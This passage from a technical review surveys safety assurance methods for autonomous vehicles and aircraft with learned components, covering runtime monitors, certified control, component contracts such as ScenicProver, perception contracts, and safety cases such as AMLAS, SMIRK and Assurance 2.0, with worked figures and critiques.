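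The ASTM aircraft standard addresses this in principle. It requires fallbacks to use only data that engineers have good reason to trust, and an additional component checks the incoming data first. This component can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, or a reading that conflicts with other sensors or the laws of motion. But a report that the road is empty may pass all these checks and still be wrong. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs could also trigger the fallback, but it would miss errors on familiar ones.

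Engineers could give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues think this is unlikely to be enough, because it is hard to build a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and also prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a monitor that brakes when at least 10% of its lidar beams bounce back from something close is easy to verify, but it would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. With a lower threshold, it might brake for falling snow. A program that distinguishes snow from obstacles could solve both problems, but it would make the monitor harder to verify.

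#### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose an alternative, certified control, which relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main controller does the difficult work of interpreting the scene, then must give the monitor evidence, which they call a certificate, that its next action is safe.

In their lidar example, the controller removes the points it believes to be snow and passes on the rest. Each remaining point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. In the full design, the sensor signs its readings digitally so that the controller can select points but not invent them. The monitor then checks that

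- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points reach across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If all this is true, the stopping distance cannot contain an obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps. The monitor does not have to recognise snow, because if the controller misclassifies a branch as snow and removes the branch's points, this leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

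Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear apart from confetti, and rejected them when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitor errs.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct by hand. The code for producing the certificate had 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them from two general software libraries. Counting only newly written code would make the difference smaller, but an assessor would also have to trust the libraries if the monitor used them.

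The certificate proves less than a driver might want. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap, so the car would stop for both. Obstacles can also fit between the points. If a scanner's rows of beams are 2 degrees apart, they are almost 0.9 metres apart at a distance of 25 metres, so the certificate could not rule out a crouching child. The monitor also needs the lane's location, which usually requires a camera. Jackson and colleagues designed certificates for lane markings too, but had not verified the code that checks them. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands may not produce any evidence for a certificate.

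#### Filters that allow for error

Another reply is to accept that measurements are imperfect and require the action to be safe for every state consistent with them. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work that built this requirement into barrier functions, and their own method follows the same principle by responding to the riskiest possible state.

Suppose the braking car's detector stays within the limits assumed earlier, a delay of a quarter of a second and an error of half a metre. At 20 metres a second, the car could travel 5 metres before the detector's report arrives. Adding that and the half-metre error to the braking distance of 25 metres gives 30.5 metres. On a street where people might step out 15 metres ahead, the delay and error reduce the highest speed at which the car could stop in time from about 35 miles an hour with perfect perception to about 30.

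The guarantee then depends on the error limits. If the detector sometimes takes a full second, the car can still hit someone. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to require real perception to always include the true state in the set of possible states.

Engineers can also build monitors that work with probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on the ground. The monitor receives only camera-based estimates of where the vehicles are. It calculates the probability that one will come too close and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

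The probabilities of the vehicles' movements are uncertain, so Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each one and have the monitor use the most dangerous values. For example, if a waiting vehicle has a 10% to 30% chance of entering the runway, and a higher chance means more danger, the monitor uses 30%. They prove that if the true values lie within the ranges, the monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor would with the same observations. But even an ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular landing, because the camera may not show the danger.

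A separate sensor for the monitor would help most if its failures did not coincide with the main sensor's, since errors that affect both sensors can defeat the architecture.

### When there is no safe fallback

A car can usually stop, although stopping in fast traffic is dangerous. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback has to be able to fly it. The fallback might hold a steady course or climb away from the ground, but neither helps in every situation, and climbing is no use after the engines have failed.

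ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which each fallback can keep the system safe and those in which each monitor can detect trouble. The architecture covers only conditions where at least one monitor and at least one fallback work, and designers must ensure that nobody uses the system outside them. This rule prevents designers from claiming safety where they have no fallback, but the conditions that remain may be too limited for the system to be useful.

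One solution is to choose a less ambitious fallback and limit where the system operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for an unmanned cargo aircraft that flies over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses a virtual boundary, the safety system ends the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. This protects people on the ground but would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

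Another option is to rely on a person. In one of the standard's examples, the pilot is the second fallback for a machine-learning autopilot, after an automatic one. That may work for a trained pilot who is flying the aircraft anyway. It is less convincing for someone who watches an automated system for hours, like the operator in the Tempe crash, because attention declines when there is little to do.

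### What caution costs

A monitor has to intervene early enough to keep the system safe while preserving the benefits of the learned component. Ullrich and colleagues observe that designs that switch from an AI system to a traditional one at a safety threshold can be used widely but limit what the AI system can do. Unnecessary emergency stops are also a hazard, so ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching back and forth.

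Some of this caution comes from poor estimates of what the fallback can do. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small set of states, the monitor has to switch to the fallback as soon as the system leaves that set. Jäger and colleagues reduced this caution in two ways. Their monitor considered only the curves the robot was about to meet, instead of every curve it might ever meet. It could also choose between a slow fallback that could recover from more situations and a faster one that returned the robot to its path sooner. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the monitor switched, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the fallbacks used alone. This gave the learned controller slightly more room while keeping the robot within its limit.

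Blending the two controllers' commands avoids sudden switches, but the blend can be less safe than either command alone. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average of their commands takes the car straight into it.

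## The view that contracts should join the components

A monitor that allows for a late or inaccurate detector works only if somebody has stated how late and inaccurate the detector can be. A proof about the controller needs the same statement. Supporters of contracts want engineers to write such statements for every component, check each one by the method that suits it, and derive the safety of the whole system from them.

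Supporters of contracts base their argument on how companies build cars. A manufacturer might buy its radar from one supplier and its camera from another, write the braking software itself, and retrain the detector every few months. Engineers can prove properties of a short braking program, measure the brakes on a track and test a neural network in simulation, but no single method suits all three. If they test only the complete car, every retraining invalidates their results, and they can't use what the suppliers already know about their sensors. With contracts, they can combine a proof, a measurement and a simulation in one argument, and after a change they recheck only the affected contracts.

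### How contracts combine

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and G is what it guarantees about its outputs. A run of the system satisfies the contract if A implies G in that run. The braking car might have these two:

- Detector: assuming daylight and a clean lens, it reports every pedestrian in the car's path within a quarter of a second and locates her to within half a metre.
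- Controller and brakes: assuming reports that good, a dry road and a speed of at most 20 metres a second, the car stops before it reaches anyone who steps out at least 31 metres ahead.

Composition joins the component contracts into one contract for the car. The detector's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption about the detector's reports, so the combined contract doesn't need that assumption. It still assumes daylight, a clean lens, a dry road and a speed within the limit, because no component guarantees them. Under those conditions, the car stops for anyone who steps out at least 31 metres ahead.

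Refinement lets engineers replace one contract with another. Contract 1 refines contract 2 if it assumes no more than contract 2 and guarantees at least as much wherever contract 2 applies. Formally, A₂ must imply A₁, and (A₁ ⇒ G₁) must imply (A₂ ⇒ G₂). The contract for a new detector that also works at night and reports within a fifth of a second would refine the detector contract above, so the manufacturer could install the new detector without redoing the braking calculation. Engineers also use refinement at the end of the argument to show that the composed contract implies the safety requirement.

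A run satisfies the contract automatically if the assumption fails. For example, a car that hits somebody at night has not broken the contract above. A high probability of satisfying a contract therefore means little unless its assumptions usually hold.

Learned components rarely meet their contracts every time, so engineers also need to combine their failure probabilities. Suppose the detector's contract fails in at most a fraction p of runs and the controller's in at most a fraction q. By the union bound, both contracts hold with probability at least 1 − p − q, regardless of how the failures are related. If p is 2% and q is 1%, the car's contract holds in at least 97% of runs.

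The rule doesn't require engineers to assume independence, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. With 20 components that each fail in up to 1% of runs, the combined guarantee is only 80%. The rule also captures little of the benefit of backup sensors, because separate contracts for a camera and a radar cannot establish how rarely both miss the same person. The manufacturer would need a further contract for the pair.

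### ScenicProver's braking car

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) turned these rules into software. It builds on Scenic, a programming language in which engineers describe a range of scenes and how likely each one is. The engineers write a contract for each component and support it with a proof, simulated tests or an assumption from outside. A separate program, Lean, checks the proofs. ScenicProver then calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its contract, and prints the evidence for each step.

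The main example is an emergency brake that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the vehicle in front. It has three sensors that measure the gap:

- a radar, which its maker guarantees to within 0.1 metres if the vehicle in front is at least 1.8 metres wide;
- a laser, which its maker guarantees to within 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow;
- a camera with a learned model, which has no guarantee.

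A filter passes on the median of the radar, laser and camera readings. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them, so if the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true gap, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof covers scenes with a wide vehicle and no rain or snow, which make up 35% of the total, and they used all eight hours of their simulation time on the other 65%.

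They also proved that the software commands full braking whenever the measured gap is too small. They assumed that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car by a set amount in at least 99% of runs. The simulations gave a lower limit of 95.59% on the probability of an accurate gap measurement. The lower limit for the whole car is therefore 95.59% + 99% − 100%, or 94.59%.

The limits for the gap and the brakes each have 99.9% confidence, meaning the method used to set them would set a limit too high at most once in a thousand attempts. Vin and colleagues multiply the two to get 99.8% for the car. Multiplying requires the evidence for the two limits to be independent, but not the failures. The assumption makes little difference here, because adding the two 0.1% risks of error, which doesn't require independence, also gives 99.8%.

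For comparison, they spent another eight hours on simulations without the sensor makers' guarantees and got a limit of 91.55%. This baseline also used separate contracts for the software and the brakes, and its simulations checked only the measured gap, although the paper describes it as testing the system as a single block. In their results, 15 minutes of simulation with the guarantees gave a better limit than eight hours without them.

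The published counts cast doubt on the size of this gain. In the difficult 65% of scenes, the measured gap was wrong in 5.4% of usable runs. If the sensors always work in the other 35%, as the argument assumes, errors should have appeared in about 3.5% of baseline runs. They appeared in 6.1%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the baseline contained more difficult scenes, in which case a fair comparison would have shown the guarantees raising the limit by only about 0.2 percentage points. Or perhaps the simulated sensors also failed in conditions where their makers' guarantees apply, in which case the figure of 94.59% rests on a false assumption.

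### A drone beside a wall

The second example is better evidence for the method. A drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position from satellite signals and a camera that tracks ground features. The assumed guarantees for the sensors and the drone's flight response apply together in 53% of scenes, so Vin and colleagues simulated only the other 47%. Unlike in the first example, the baseline simulated the whole drone in all conditions.

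| | Car, baseline | Car, with sensor guarantees | Drone, baseline | Drone, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation time | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Share of scenes covered by proof | 0% | 35% | 0% | 53% |
| Usable simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs with a violation | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower limit for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
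| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

When no run fails, the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence depends only on the number of runs. If the drone's true success rate were 99.61%, it would complete 1,752 runs without a failure only about once in a thousand attempts. With contracts, every scene under the guaranteed conditions also counts as a success, which brings the total to 3,718 runs for almost the same computing time. This lowers the limit on the failure rate from about 1 flight in 250 to about 1 in 500.

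That saving helps, but meeting a safety requirement may still take years of simulation. To show at the same confidence that fewer than one flight in a million fails, the baseline would need about 3.6 years at the same simulation speed, and proving 53% of the scenes would cut that to 1.7 years. Contracts would help far more if engineers could prove nearly all the scenes, but the scenes they can't prove are often the ones that depend most on the learned component.

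Vin and colleagues also acknowledge that they simplified both examples, and they leave a larger industrial study to future work. The simulated sensors took the true distance or position and added random errors, so neither example contained a real vision network. The car's top-level contract assumes that the car starts from a standstill and that neither vehicle exceeds a speed of 5.4, presumably in metres a second, or about 12 miles an hour.

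The proofs might become a bottleneck in such a study. The car proofs took significant time to write by hand, partly because they involve a kind of arithmetic for which no algorithm can settle every question. For the drone, the team used an AI coding assistant, which wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Lean rejects faulty proofs whoever writes them, so this is a good use for an unreliable assistant. But people still have to choose the contracts, and Lean can't detect when a contract leaves out a hazard.

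### Contracts for cameras

To apply the method to a real vision network, engineers need a contract that relates its reports to the true state of the world. Miao and colleagues define a perception contract as a map M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of reports the network may produce. The contract has to meet two conditions within a chosen safe region R:

- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment that the contract covers, the network's actual report belongs to M(x).
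- Correctness: from every state in R, the controller's response to any report in M(x) keeps the system in R.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and its reported position may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres. A car 0.9 metres left of centre will receive a report between 0.6 and 1.2 metres left, so a sensible controller always steers right. If the error could reach 1 metre, the report might place the car slightly right of centre, and the controller would steer it out of the lane.

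Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion. Conformance depends on the network, the camera and the weather, and Miao and colleagues explain that researchers check it on recorded inputs and outputs. The contract therefore reduces the uncertainty about perception to one statement that engineers can test but still can't prove for all conditions.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using both the data and the safety requirement. It finds the states and environments in which the aircraft can land safely, and can also reveal conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. A manufacturer could then exclude those conditions from the operational domain or improve the network.

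#### An aircraft on a taxiway

Several teams have studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues wrote scenarios in Scenic and ran them in a flight simulator. They traced the failures to their causes and retrained the network, which removed several types of failure and improved how well the whole system drove.

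In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the 24-layer network with a table of measured error rates to calculate the probability of a failure. To build the table, they divided headings into three classes, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it output each class.

| True class | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 |
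|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance from the line and joined both tables to simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A model checker can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, because the tables replace the network.

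Because the simplified model draws a new error at every step, it can underestimate the probability of repeated errors. If the true class is 2, the network reports the wrong class for 48% of images. Under the model, the probability of five wrong reports in a row is about 2.7%, but it could be as high as 48% if glare affects all five images in the same way.

The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added, which rejects images on which the network seems less likely to be right and has the system take another picture. About 82% of the test images passed, so in the model, the chance that three pictures in a row fail is only 0.6%. But a picture taken a moment later from almost the same place will often have the same glare.

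The team assumed that the test images represent real use and that conditions do not change over time, and they describe relaxing these assumptions as challenging. Peper and colleagues partly address this with a method for checking such a model in a new environment. However, they recommend summarising the result by the median confidence over all states, because some states have too little data for the minimum to be useful. The model may then fit up to half of the states less well than the summary suggests. These could easily include states near the edge of the taxiway, since aircraft seldom go there.

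#### What any network would have to do

Engineers can also work in the other direction and ask what a network must do for the aircraft to be safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) began with the controller and the aircraft, without the network. They first checked that the aircraft stays safe if every report from the network is correct, which exposes faults in the controller. Then a program searched backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of reports that could lead to them.

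The result is the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees the modelled aircraft stays safe, so any network that violates it could let the aircraft fail. This assumption gives the network's developers a requirement derived from the needs of the whole system, which they otherwise lack.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real network meets the assumption in all conditions. They suggest using the assumption to guide training and testing, or to monitor the network in service. A monitor cannot check it directly, because the assumption compares the reports with the aircraft's true position, which is not available on board. They therefore derived a stricter version that uses only the reports, but a monitor based on this version may stop the aircraft when there is no danger.

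### Systems built around contracts

Zheng and colleagues propose designing the whole system so that it has points where contracts can apply. Their design, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, is for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many tasks. In the stack, a foundation model helps turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and relations. It may also generate candidate plans, tests and contracts, but it does not control the vehicle directly. Independent tools check its output wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct.

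Tests and proofs then refer to the same objects as the contracts do. For example, if a test shows that the description sometimes omits cyclists at dusk, engineers can change the relevant contract and repeat the proofs that depend on it. While the vehicle runs, a monitor and a verified fallback controller, arranged as in Simplex, use the limits that the tests and proofs established.

The stack is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues report no experiment with a complete system of this kind. They list open problems, including writing the specifications, keeping the description faithful to the physical scene and combining different kinds of evidence. They also warn that a contract records what engineers expect of a component but does not guarantee it, so someone still has to show that the component meets the contract.

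Some developers are moving away from such designs towards end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands. These networks may contain no separate detector whose output a contract could limit. Zheng and colleagues would answer that engineers should build explicit interfaces into safety-critical systems. A manufacturer whose end-to-end network drives better than its modular system would see this requirement as a real drawback.

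A contract can also treat the whole network as one component. ScenicProver's contracts can refer to the positions of objects in the simulated world as well as to signals between components. For example, a contract might require the network to command full braking if a pedestrian is less than 31 metres ahead in the car's path. Engineers could test this in simulation and combine it with a contract for the brakes. But they would lose much of the benefit of contracts, because they would have to retest the entire driving function after every retraining.

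Even with clear interfaces, changing one component can affect others. A proof in Lean covers every possible run and stays valid when another component changes, but a test result in ScenicProver is a probability over the runs that the complete system produces. If engineers make the controller follow other cars more closely, the sensors will work in different situations and their error rate may change. Strictly, engineers would then have to repeat the sensor tests, which weakens the claim that they need to retest only what has changed. Perception contracts may avoid this problem because they limit the error in each state instead of the average error over a drive. A new controller then needs no new perception data as long as the car stays within the states and environments that the contract covers.

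Any mistakes in the simulation or in the assumptions taken from suppliers also carry over into the probabilities. Vin and colleagues say their results are sound for the simulated system, but they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. In the braking example, they treat the sensor makers' guarantees as certain. If the radar and the laser each broke its guarantee in 1% of the scenes that the proof covers, the limit for the whole car could fall by 0.7 percentage points.

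Supporters can fairly reply that every method depends on assumptions and that contracts at least list them. An assessor who doubts the radar guarantee can ask for measurements and see how a lower figure would change the result for the car. But contracts list only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. Uber's designers did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and contracts would have exposed that gap only if somebody had thought to write the assumption down.

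## The view that a safety case should join the evidence

Some of the evidence for the braking car cannot be expressed in a contract. An assessor wants to know whether the team looked hard enough for hazards, whether people labelled the training images carefully, and whether the simulated streets resemble real ones. The answers come from meeting records, audits and expert judgement, and no program can combine these with a proof or a failure rate. Supporters of safety cases say that only an explicit argument that states why each item bears on a hazard can combine such different kinds of evidence.

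The argument for joining the evidence in a safety case is strongest when one item depends on another. Suppose engineers prove that the car stops in time if the detector reports a pedestrian within a quarter of a second. The proof is of little use without tests of the detector's delay, and those tests are of little use if the recordings are labelled wrongly. Somebody also has to judge whether the recordings resemble the roads where people will drive. A folder with the proof, the test report and the labelling records would hold most of this evidence, but an assessor could easily miss that a labelling mistake undermines the proof.

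*ACCESS* (2024) gives an example of such a combination, a safety case for an underwater vehicle that includes formal verification of a model of the vehicle's safety controller. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), one NASA report calls assurance cases, which include safety cases, the most suitable way to present the arguments and evidence for increasingly autonomous systems.

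### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test data, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, "the detector found 96% of pedestrians in our tests" is evidence, and "the car is safe around pedestrians" is a claim. To connect the two, the developers have to argue that 96% is enough and that the tests resemble real driving.

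Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in goal structuring notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, and arrows lead down to smaller claims and finally to evidence. The notation has its own names for the parts:

| Element | What it records | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The car stops before it reaches anyone who steps out at least 31 metres ahead |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Daylight, a dry road, at most 20 metres a second |
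| Strategy | How the argument divides the claim | Argue separately about detection and braking |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true | The lens is clean |
| Solution | Evidence | Measurements of braking distance on a test track |

A reader can quickly find a goal with nothing beneath it in a GSN diagram, but judging whether the evidence is good enough is much harder. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN offers little guidance on this, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram only to document decisions they have already made.

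### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York developed a method that tells engineers which claims to make about a learned component and what evidence to collect. It is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, taking account of backup components and human oversight.
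2. **Requirements.** It translates these into requirements that engineers can check on a model.
3. **Data.** It states what the data must contain, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** It trains the model and tests it on the internal set.
5. **Verification.** It checks the model by formal proof or by tests on data that had no influence on training.
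6. **Deployment.** It installs the model in the system and tests them together in the operational domain.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN template with its own claims and evidence. The completed templates form the component's safety case. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

The second stage shows why the argument matters. In one of the guidance's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The team translates this into a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. The team then has to explain why a box 10% too wide will not make the car misjudge the pedestrian's position.

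AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, and the template explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct. If the engineers who wrote them overlooked people crossing outside a crosswalk, as Uber's engineers did, a team could complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

Support for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers that safety case. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), SACE has eight stages and derives safety requirements by analysing the autonomous system in its environment. It is intended for domains that are complex but known.

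### SMIRK, a published safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK's pedestrian recognition and published the complete safety case. To keep the operational domain as simple as they could, they limited it to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

They began with the requirement that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Of the two hazards this covers, they rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver can do nothing about sudden unnecessary braking. The team then set numerical targets for objects that the radar places less than four seconds from a collision:

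- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy;
- miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres;
- produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image;
- locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres;
- process at least 10 images a second.

The 80-metre distance fits the domain, since a car at top speed covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The 93% is harder to justify. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in their own tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

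The requirement about sequences limits repeated misses. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of images would miss two or more in about 4% of sequences. To meet the requirement, it could miss only about 3% of images, and one sequence in a hundred could still contain two or more misses.

#### Data and unfamiliar objects

The team generated its images in a simulator, using a stationary car and the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue. Each figure appeared in 616 combinations of speed, direction and distance, making 4,928 scenarios. The development data contained only three figures, all adults. The team kept the others, including the only child, for the final tests, to check whether the network recognised people unlike those in its training data.

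The team used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders in another 100 scenarios to represent objects that should not trigger braking. Real roads have animals, which the team mentions as a possible cause of false braking. Borg and colleagues list the limited value of simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

SMIRK detects unfamiliar inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data. SMIRK runs this check only after the main network detects a pedestrian. It then applies simple rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly, and brakes if its overall confidence is high enough.

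The autoencoder can therefore prevent braking but never start it. If a person in an unusual costume looks unfamiliar, SMIRK may leave the braking to the driver. In the runtime assurance examples, by contrast, the car brakes when the monitor detects a problem. SMIRK's design is reasonable when an attentive driver is in control, but a manufacturer could not reuse this part of the argument for a driverless car.

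#### What the case establishes

AMLAS requires 34 documents and other items of evidence, so even this simple component needed a large safety case. Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's learned component. But they ran all their tests in simulation and warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The experts who inspected the requirements and the data plan worked in automotive research, but they came from the same organisations as Borg and colleagues. A certification authority would probably want a more independent review.

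### SimLingo and the problem of instructions

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known ways of failing. Developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it. The supplier may also update the model outside the system owner's control, so the model in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

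SimLingo is a camera-based driving system built on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and text into driving actions. It can follow instructions in ordinary language, which creates a new hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two reusable arguments for such systems, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. To develop them, the team listed five functions that SimLingo should perform and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, then worked out what could happen in each situation if a function failed. They also extended the usual hazard analysis to record what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

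Yu and colleagues then used the patterns in a safety case whose top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in a driving simulator. However, they report no measurements of how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or obeys safe ones. In their procedure, engineers look in the system's documents for evidence for each of the lowest claims, but there is no step for a claim that lacks evidence. They do say that the claims can help engineers identify remaining safety problems.

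The missing evidence will be difficult to collect because an instruction is safe or dangerous only in context. "Turn left" may be harmless on an empty road but deadly when a cyclist is passing. To reject the instruction when a cyclist is passing, the network has to detect the cyclist, so the argument about instructions depends on the unsolved problems of perception. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, conflicts between different kinds of input, and uncertainty to future work.

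### The search for defeaters

A team can fill in every box of a template and still have a weak argument. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, engineers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. They must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

Suppose the claim is that the braking car's detector reports every pedestrian within a quarter of a second in daylight, and the evidence is a test on 10,000 recordings. One possible defeater is that the recordings come from the same streets as the training data. Another is that the test contains no wheelchair users. The team could answer both by collecting new recordings. A third might be that a low sun blinds the camera. If tests confirmed this, the team would have to improve the detector or narrow the claim.

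Chen and colleagues explain that Assurance 2.0 also limits the steps engineers may take from one claim to another. They can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate a result or bring in evidence. A side claim justifies each step. For example, if engineers divide "the car stops in time" into detection and braking, they need a side claim that nothing else can delay the car. The one-second hold before emergency braking in Uber's system would have been a defeater for that side claim.

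The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. This standard is demanding because engineers have to consider defeaters that nobody has raised yet. Chen and colleagues try to make the search more systematic with a checklist that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment for requirements, for testing and for the period after deployment. It should help teams find neglected subjects, but it can't establish that they have found every problem.

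### Updating confidence in use

A safety case describes what engineers knew when they wrote it. If roads or weather later differ from what they expected, their confidence should change. Some researchers calculate these changes with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the usual values are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

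With no observations, uncertainty is 1. As observations accumulate, it approaches zero.

#### Traffic cones

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956. Herd and Heinemann then added uncertainty because they did not know how good the test data were.

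While a simulated car drove, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time. It counted a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Without the extra uncertainty, simply adding ten frames with three violations to the earlier results would have lowered the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The method therefore adds a penalty that moves belief to disbelief as soon as violations occur. In the simulations, belief fell promptly after violations and recovered slowly. A short night-time drive provided too little evidence to remove much of the uncertainty.

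The fast response is useful as a warning, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The starting belief of 0.956 is the share of cones that the network found, not the probability that the network is good enough. The test would make it almost certain that the network met a requirement to find 90% of cones and almost certain that it fell short of a requirement to find 99%, but the starting belief would be 0.956 in both cases. The penalty makes the later values even harder to read as probabilities, and Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their update deliberately departs from the standard probabilistic one.

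The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator provided their true positions, which a car on a real road would not have.

#### CUBICS

An overall figure can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate opinion for each. When the situation is uncertain, they split each new result among the possible ones. In a simulation of 5,000 observations across eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates approached those rates.

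The researchers then tested a recent version of the YOLO detector on 10,000 road photographs. The table shows how well it detected people.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

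The apparently precise overall rate of 65.3% gives almost no information about fog. The estimate for fog comes from only 22 people, so the true rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%. An engineer who saw the separate figures could exclude fog from the operational domain or collect more photographs taken in fog.

These rates do not measure how often a car would fail to brake, because the method counts a distant, mostly hidden person the same as someone standing directly in front of the car. The estimates also depend on correct labels for the conditions. When the researchers deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it did.

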